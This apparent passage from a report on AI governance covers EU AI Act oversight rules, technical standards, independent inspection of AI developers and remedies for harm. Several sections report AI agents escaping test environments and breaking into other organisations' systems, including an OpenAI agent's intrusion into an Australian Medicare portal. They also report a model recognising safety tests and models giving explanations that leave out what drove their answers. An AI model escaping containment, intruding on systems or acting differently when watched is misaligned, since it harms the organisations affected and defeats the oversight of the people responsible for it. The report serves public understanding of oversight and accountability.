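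**Article 14 of the EU AI Act.** Here the principle becomes law, for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems that rank emergency patients for treatment. The provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
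- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the hospital has to give this job to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. That covers much of what Leo means by "effective" and "informed". What he means by "responsible" is mostly a matter of liability law.

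Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But legislators can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. When Leo asked for human control in October, his examples were a person on a list of suspects and a person in a border-control database, and both fall within the areas where the requirement can be waived.

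These rules were originally due to apply to uses such as emergency triage from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for triage and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A major reason was that the technical standards weren't ready.

The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for AI. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, transparency and logging. Companies don't have to follow such a standard. But once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement, so most companies will treat it as if it were law.

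The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop international standards on the same subject. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify against it. The certificate applies to the organisation, so a developer with excellent procedures could hold one and still sell a ranking system that a tired nurse can't overrule. ISO and IEC have also worked on a document about human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, but it is guidance, so an auditor can't fail a company for departing from it.

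Suppose the standard for the ranking system required that a nurse be able to move a patient up the list within ten seconds, and that the system record each change. A tester could check both in an afternoon. If the standard also required nurses to notice at least nine out of ten serious errors, the tester would have to plant errors in realistic cases, recruit nurses, and watch them work under normal pressure. The result might not hold for a hospital with fewer staff.

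A standard for human oversight needs to test whether people catch an AI system's mistakes in practice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. If he is right, a hospital could fully meet a standard that requires an override button and logs while its nurses approve almost everything the machine suggests.

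The AI Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so the developer of the ranking system would check its own work, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. An outside body would get involved if the software also counted as a medical device in a higher-risk class.

### Where the process breaks down

Much of the trouble comes from vague words that each stage leaves for the next to define. Article 14 requires oversight that works "effectively", through measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". Legislators often choose such words because they can't foresee every case or couldn't agree. The standards committee then has to decide what counts as effective. If it also fails to agree, it can ask the provider to define and document suitable oversight measures, and the tester will then check only that the document exists.

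Standards bodies are also slow, partly for good reasons. They work by consensus, circulate drafts for comment and rely heavily on volunteers. CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, including the option to skip a final vote on some drafts. Skipping the vote saves a few months but gives up some of the consensus that makes people trust a standard.

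Companies have a large say in the drafting. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reported that more than half of the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. The group opposes corporate lobbying and is unlikely to judge companies generously. Still, the imbalance isn't surprising, because experts have to spend years in meetings, and a technology company can pay for that more easily than a patients' group can. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the European work, but the national standards bodies hold the votes.

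The companies' presence is defensible because a committee without engineers would probably write requirements that nobody could meet or measure. But some of the decisions aren't about engineering, and engineers have no special authority on them. For example, deciding how many of the system's errors a nurse may miss before the system becomes unacceptable depends on how one weighs the patients it harms against those it helps by saving time.

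AI models also change faster than the texts. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. The OECD revised its principles after five years, and *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* proposes an update to South Korea's after the same interval. By contrast, a developer may update a model several times a year. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but when a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

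Human oversight is especially sensitive to updates. Nurses learn over time which mistakes their system tends to make. If a new version makes fewer but different mistakes, the nurses may trust it more and catch fewer of them, and the old test results are a poor guide to how well they will do. A standard could require a new trial after each major update, but that would be costly and might lead hospitals to keep an older, worse model.

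### Who decides what counts as moral

In no. 107 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that making AI more moral won't suffice "if that morality is determined by a few", which seems to conflict with his October premise. ICLRS's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026), a commentary from a centre for law and religion, highlights his fear that whoever controls AI will build their own moral outlook into it as an "invisible infrastructure". He therefore wants people to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and judge them by "shared standards of social justice".

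It isn't obvious what is left to discuss if the principles are already known. An institution may be acting too soon if it starts putting the frameworks into practice while they still need open debate.

Distinguishing a principle from the detailed rules for applying it removes part of the tension. Everyone can know that people should oversee machines without knowing how often a nurse must intervene, and no. 107 would then call for debate about how often. On this reading, its warning applies to standards committees as much as to AI companies, because a few dozen specialists who define "effective" oversight for a continent are also determining morality for others, even if they consider the work technical.

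But Leo's phrase "ethical frameworks" sounds broader than that. A framework includes the reasons behind the principles and their order of importance, and Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines didn't settle which principles should take priority or how to resolve conflicts between them. His test also requires that people agree on the "shared standards of social justice" before using them to judge anything else.

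Some Catholics would answer that the standards are true whether or not anyone agrees. The Catholic Register reports that Umbrello, a co-author of *Can AI Ever Be Human?*, considers no. 107 especially potent and sees a choice between objective moral values and relativism. He believes the fullness of truth is found in the Catholic Church. For someone with this view, open debate is a way to find and apply moral truths, so it is compatible with already knowing some principles. But an international standard needs the consent of governments such as China's and India's, which won't accept the Church as the judge of moral truth.

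In his August address to Catholic legislators, Leo XIV returned to no. 107 and applied it to oversight at local, national and international level. He held that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values of AI, which would presumably apply to a religious majority on a standards committee as well.

Oxford AI Ethics' *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* welcomes much of the encyclical but objects to the idea of writing morality down. It criticises the Pope for calling for an ethical code, and sees the same idea behind the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. It objects to such a code whether few people or many write it. No. 107 doesn't use the word "code", and open discussion of frameworks is a looser demand. But the shared standards that Leo requested in October have to be written down so that people can check conduct against them. Mittelstadt's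 view of ethics as a process suggests a compromise, in which standards are written down but stay open to revision.

For that to work, outsiders must be able to read the standard and influence it. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so a nurse who wanted to read the rules on oversight might have to pay for a copy. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing European standards that form part of EU law, which should help in Europe. An institution that took no. 107 seriously could go further by publishing its drafts, paying for patients and nurses to attend the meetings, and explaining why it chose one error rate over another, although each step would slow a process that is already late.

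## Who can inspect AI developers independently

Leo asked for independent oversight of AI developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of the hospital's ranking system can mostly check its own compliance with standards. Companies that build frontier AI are subject to some independent oversight at the end of 2026. The European Union has strong legal powers but has hardly used them yet, and most other inspectors rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

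### From access to consequences

An inspector who wants to find out whether a new model is likely to break into other people's computers first needs access to the model without its filters and to the developer's records of how it has behaved so far. She can't learn much from the public chatbot, because filters block many requests.

The inspector then tests the model, which is difficult because the model may notice the test. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that evaluates AI models, found that one of Anthropic's Claude models often recognised when it was in a safety test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than elsewhere, so the inspector can learn more from records of its ordinary work than from another test.

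Next she has to reach a finding. If the model attacks another computer in three out of a thousand attempts, she needs a standard to decide whether three is too many. She then publishes the finding so that hospitals, other experts and other governments can use it. Finally, someone imposes a consequence, such as a required repair, a fine or a ban on releasing the model.

If inspectors can't publish, their findings stay private, even when they have seen everything. A regulator that can ban a model but can't examine it has to trust the developer's description.

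### Four tests of independence

A developer can control an inspector by paying her, choosing what she sees or approving what she publishes, and it can also ignore her. So it makes sense to ask who pays, who grants access, who may publish and who can order a halt.

Some of the best evidence about payment comes from an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed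 several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole result.

Halting a model can mean keeping it off the market, or stopping the developer from training it or using it inside the company. The power to stop sales isn't always enough, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
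| EU AI Office | EU taxpayers | The Commission can demand it | The Commission, apart from business secrets | The Commission, for sales in the EU |
| British and US testing institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | The institute, within the agreement | Not the institute |
| Private evaluators | The developer or donors | The developer | The evaluator, sometimes only with the developer's approval | The developer |
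| The developer's own review | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### The AI Office in Brussels

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), it has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The Office gained the power to compel cooperation on 2 August 2026; before that, it could only ask for it.

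*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers. The EU AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then require changes. *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission edition) allows an evaluation when the documents are insufficient or when the Office is investigating a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards.

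The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for everything the developer's employees can access, including the source code, the machines that run the model, and its weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves). The developer may not slow the model down or restrict it in ways that would spoil the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off the logs that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and might train the model to pass them.

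The Commission can send outside experts in its place. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. The developer may object to an expert in writing.

Many of these experts will probably come from the Scientific Panel, 60 specialists whom the European Commission has appointed for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and all members must declare their interests. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be hard to find 60 people who understand frontier AI and have never worked with the companies that build it.

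If an evaluation raises serious concern, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also accept an offer from the developer and make it binding. Under *Article 101*, a developer who ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than 9 billion euros. The same maximum applies to a developer who refuses access, so keeping inspectors out to hide a serious breach doesn't lower the maximum fine.

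Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the European market even before it opens proceedings, based on a first impression that the developer has broken the law.

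The Office does less well on publication. The implementing regulation includes detailed protections for business secrets but no duty to publish evaluation results. The Commission can disclose information a developer considers secret if there is an overriding interest, but it must first give notice and deal with objections. So a hospital might rely on a model for months without learning that inspectors had found a fault.

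The Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the safety unit, which would use the new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

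Inspectors also need ways to learn that something is wrong. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and complaint tools for the public and for firms that build on someone else's model. These reports may be as useful as the fines, because a few dozen officials can't watch every laboratory.

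### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies disclosed the incidents and voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

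Virkkunen didn't name the two companies when she spoke about the requests in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported two days later that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission is therefore still getting access to records in these two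 cases. Opening an investigation wouldn't establish that either company broke the law.

The companies may not have to answer for these incidents under the AI Act. Both were running tests when their agents escaped, and the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also leaves out models that developers are still using for research or prototypes.

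*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers models still in testing. The European Commission says developers must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with pre-training, when the model learns from huge amounts of data. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. He calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

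Both positions are reasonable. Legislators wanted to spare researchers the paperwork that comes with selling a product, and Gori's reading is consistent with that aim. But a duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model would serve little purpose if it began only after the developer had finished testing. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not really fit a model's escape.

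The facts of each case could help the Commission. Stan reports that one of the OpenAI models was the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, it would be harder to argue that the law didn't cover the model. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would shift attention from the escape to what the company did before it.

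If the companies win this argument, European inspectors will have their strongest powers over models already released to the public. A developer could use a more capable model internally for months without facing the same scrutiny.

Even a broad reading of the law wouldn't solve everything. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to send the Commission the report the Act required on an earlier incident in May. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told her that a company can answer a market restriction by saying it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require, such as no internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Such a requirement would come closer to a halt inside the laboratory.

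### Government testing institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Commerce Department set up its own institute around the same time and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both are government-funded, so neither depends on fees from AI developers.

The institutes' access to models has depended on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute test major models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both, noting that they had limited time. A developer that disliked a report could give the institutes less access to its next model, and their staff surely know this, even if it never affects what they write.

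Neither institute began with the power to stop a release, but in the United States other parts of the government have apparently acquired it in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release. Such a requirement can stop a dangerous model, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked or approved a model for safety reasons or political ones.

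Public funding doesn't determine whose interests an institute serves, either. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute, it also told the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency with that job may still test models well, but a government in Africa would have some reason to want another institute to test them too.

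The two institutes belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten founding members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China, launched it in November 2024. Christoph reports that the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. In an early joint exercise, members found that small differences in how they ran a test could affect the results. Shared methods would let a country without its own testers interpret another country's report. The network doesn't inspect anyone, and a member that learns of a dangerous model has to act under its own laws.

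### Private evaluators and the developers themselves

Developers also invite private groups to test their models. The best known include Apollo Research and METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for these evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Other evaluators charge for their work.

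Refusing payment doesn't give METR control over access or publication. When it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, and said its other published reports hadn't required such approval. Readers could at least take this condition into account, which they can't do when an evaluator keeps its contract secret.

Private evaluation may soon become much more common in the United States. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The word "hire" suggests that the developers will pay the auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. Someone else could still choose the auditors or recheck their work, which the Gujarat experiment suggests would be worthwhile.

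Safety teams inside the companies test models against policies the companies wrote themselves. These teams know the models best and can examine them from the start of training. They can also be frank in public, as when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents themselves. But the people who decide whether to act on their warnings also want to release the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, makes some of this internal work visible. Large developers have to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance around the world.

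Competition makes it harder for a company to stop on its own. Soares notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Each of them could already slow down his own company, but they discussed a pause for the whole industry, which suggests they fear what their rivals would do in the meantime.

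### Bills in the US Congress

Many of the leading developers are American, so Congress could do what the EU can't easily do and regulate them where they train their models. As of 4 December, three major bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- The *FRONTIER Act*, in the version revised by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
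- Senator Adam Schiff's *MONITOR Act* would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The *SAFE AI Act* would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act scores best on the four tests. Its evaluators would work for the government, wouldn't need an invitation, and could watch a model during training, the stage that the European exemption puts in doubt. It is also the furthest from becoming law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, have so far released only a discussion draft, after Jacobs's office published an outline on 19 November. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

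None of the three has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. A bill that passes would normally need the signature of President Trump, who opposes mandatory regulation.

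The debate has nevertheless moved toward stronger oversight. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July to set uniform national rules and avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had proposed a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

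In a letter of 16 September, campaigners asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise the Pope's October meeting, signed it. The campaigners' demand is very close to the Pope's, but they addressed a national legislature, while he called for international institutions.

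### The case against stronger inspection

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access to their models. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and each additional person with access is another target for spies and thieves. Inspectors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own machines, so that the weights never leave. The EU also requires its experts to have security procedures and keep what they learn confidential. These measures protect weights better than ideas, because an expert who has seen a clever training method will still know it if they later work for a competitor.

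Some safeguards conflict. If the Commission has the logs switched off, the developer can't study the test, but it also loses a way to notice that someone has stolen an inspector's password. The regulation permits this only as far as an evaluation needs it. A log held by a third party might serve both the Commission and the developer better.

Testing can be dangerous. The agents that broke into other organisations did so during tests, and more inspectors would mean more tests. An inspector whose test environment is less secure than the developer's could cause the kind of incident that inspections are meant to prevent. This is a strong reason to test on well-guarded machines and to inspect the developers' test environments, as Virkkunen has begun to do through her questions.

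The cost of inspection is another concern. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and calls for one federal law that overrides state laws. A developer that has to pass fifty different tests will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. But the federal law could be weak, as the campaigners feared. The original FRONTIER Act addressed cost by setting heavier duties for larger developers. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can presumably afford an inspection, and testers could save money by accepting each other's results.

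More funding won't quickly produce more experts. Christoph calls the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models even thinner than the AI Office's staff, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. An inspector doesn't need as many staff as the company she inspects, since she can concentrate on a few serious risks. But with too few, she will end up reading the developer's reports without seriously challenging them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers but needs more resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

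A small pool of experts also makes inspectors more likely to end up serving the companies they examine. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the biggest banks. After the financial crisis, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the bankers. Evaluators placed inside AI companies could become too deferential as well, so rotating them and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards would be wise.

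Capture can begin while legislators are still writing the rules for inspection. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and they know things that legislators don't, but legislators should be suspicious when a company helps to design its own inspection.

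Governments can misuse inspection too. Officials inside a laboratory would be among the first to learn what a new model can do, including how well it attacks computers, and some governments would be tempted to keep that ability for themselves. A government with the power to block releases could also use it to punish a company that criticised the president. The European system offers some protection, since the Court of Justice can review fines. But the AI Office is less independent of politics than of OpenAI, because it belongs to the same Commission that negotiates trade with the United States.

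The procedural safeguards also protect some people more than others. A developer can respond to the Commission's findings and challenge a fine in court. A company that builds products on the developer's model can complain, and if its complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing them. The implementing regulation gives no such right to a patient harmed by the model.

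## Who answers for harm, and how victims get a remedy

Inspections can keep a faulty AI system out of a hospital, but they do little for a patient the system has already harmed. That patient needs accountability, which Leo XIV explains in no. 105 of his encyclical as being able to identify who must answer for a decision, obtain reasons for it, monitor it, challenge it and get the harm repaired. These steps depend on each other, so a victim who can't complete an early one rarely gets the harm repaired.

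### What an injured patient has to do

Suppose a woman comes to the emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's AI system ranks her near the bottom of the list, she waits five hours, and her heart suffers permanent damage. She has to learn that software ranked her, why it ranked her so low, and who is responsible for it. If nobody has monitored the system, she will struggle to show that it makes this mistake more often with women than with men. She also needs a court or complaints body that can reject the hospital's version of events. Somebody has to pay her, and somebody has to correct the system before it harms another patient.

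Finding the responsible person is hard because many people contributed. One company may have trained a general-purpose model, a second adapted it to emergency medicine, and a third connected it to the hospital's records. The hospital chose the settings, and a nurse accepted the ranking. Each of them can blame another, often with some justification. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, a reading of the encyclical, the constitutional scholars Tapia and Welikala warn that people whom an algorithm excludes may find nobody to confront, no reasons to contest and no institution that can offer redress.

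In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the harm, which in the hospital would be the nurse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both Uber's safety procedures and the inattentive safety driver. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

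Reasons can be just as hard to get. A modern AI model computes its output from billions of numbers, and its developers usually can't trace a ranking to a reason a doctor would recognise. Asking the model doesn't solve this. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed two language models examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

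A victim may not need a full explanation of how the model reached its result, though. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract of ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. A hospital could do this by rerunning the ranking with one detail changed. If the patient would have moved up twenty places as a man, she has evidence to take to court, even if nobody can explain the model's calculations.

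### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how these steps work when an AI agent causes the trouble and its developer is on another continent. Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and an online portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November after a senator asked for them.

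OpenAI had given an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. Then, early on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. (The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.)

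The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The Guardian reported that the agent also got into three other systems in June.

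Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, whose security team had found it by 12 August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet, Australians might never have known about it. OpenAI then took another 29 days to report the breach, and it sent its message to an address where members of the public report security flaws. According to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), OpenAI used AI to help write the message.

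Services Australia's cybersecurity team opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived and about three months after the breach, so most of the delay came before the email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks and weren't designed to recognise something this new.

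Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee. He said OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). His statement made clear that OpenAI was responsible, and he didn't try to blame the agent. But the statement didn't explain why an agent that had failed to get data from one public body broke into another, or why OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the open internet.

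White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon also described new internal measures against rogue agents. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had checked its own records and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Both companies were examining themselves. The review acknowledges that AI developers can see far more of their models' behaviour than anyone else, and calls for them to share information promptly and in detail.

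### What law applied, and what remedy followed

Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody can prosecute an AI agent. To convict a company, the prosecutor would normally have to show that it authorised or permitted the break-in, for example through its managers or its culture. OpenAI says nobody there told the agent to do it.

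OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the breach either. Australia's data-breach scheme requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information they hold. The figures in the portal weren't personal, and OpenAI didn't hold them.

The Guardian reported that OpenAI won't face criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Neither side has announced compensation. Australia got a warning about a security flaw, an apology and a promise of better conduct. That may be roughly proportionate for a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor.

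The result would be more troubling if the agent had copied patients' records. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. A patient suing OpenAI would face much the same problem as the prosecutor, because both would have to prove a state of mind. Courts don't recognise one in the agent that did the damage, and the people who might have one didn't plan the damage.

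On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans legislation for 2027, with a new regulator that can penalise AI companies. One recommendation, which deals directly with the problem of intent, is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model, if the model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty because it lacked adequate procedures, even if its directors knew nothing about the bribe.

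Such an offence would focus the trial on what OpenAI did rather than what it wanted. The jury would consider, for example, whether OpenAI restricted the agent's internet access and whether anyone watched the agent while it worked. Engineers can testify about such things, but a jury, like an inspector, would need shared standards to judge them by.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. He argues that the companies are too rich for fines to matter, which is probably true of those with billions in revenue. However, Australia only knows about the breach because OpenAI searched its records and reported what it found. An executive who could go to prison over the results might order a less thorough search. Seemingly to address this risk, the review suggests exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents,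 as well as mandatory reporting with deadlines. The two could work together if a company got leniency for a prompt report and a much heavier penalty for concealment. But the leniency would hurt victims if it also stopped them from using the report in a lawsuit.

### Suing the developer in Europe

A prosecution may punish a company without giving the heart patient any money. She usually needs a civil claim to get compensation, and in the European Union the rules for such claims are about to improve for her. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers argued for decades over whether software was a product.

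The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. The patient therefore has to prove only that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

If the model is opaque, she might be unable to prove the defect or the cause, so the directive helps her with both. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that what is presumed is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut these presumptions, so it takes on some of the burden of explaining an opaque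 system.

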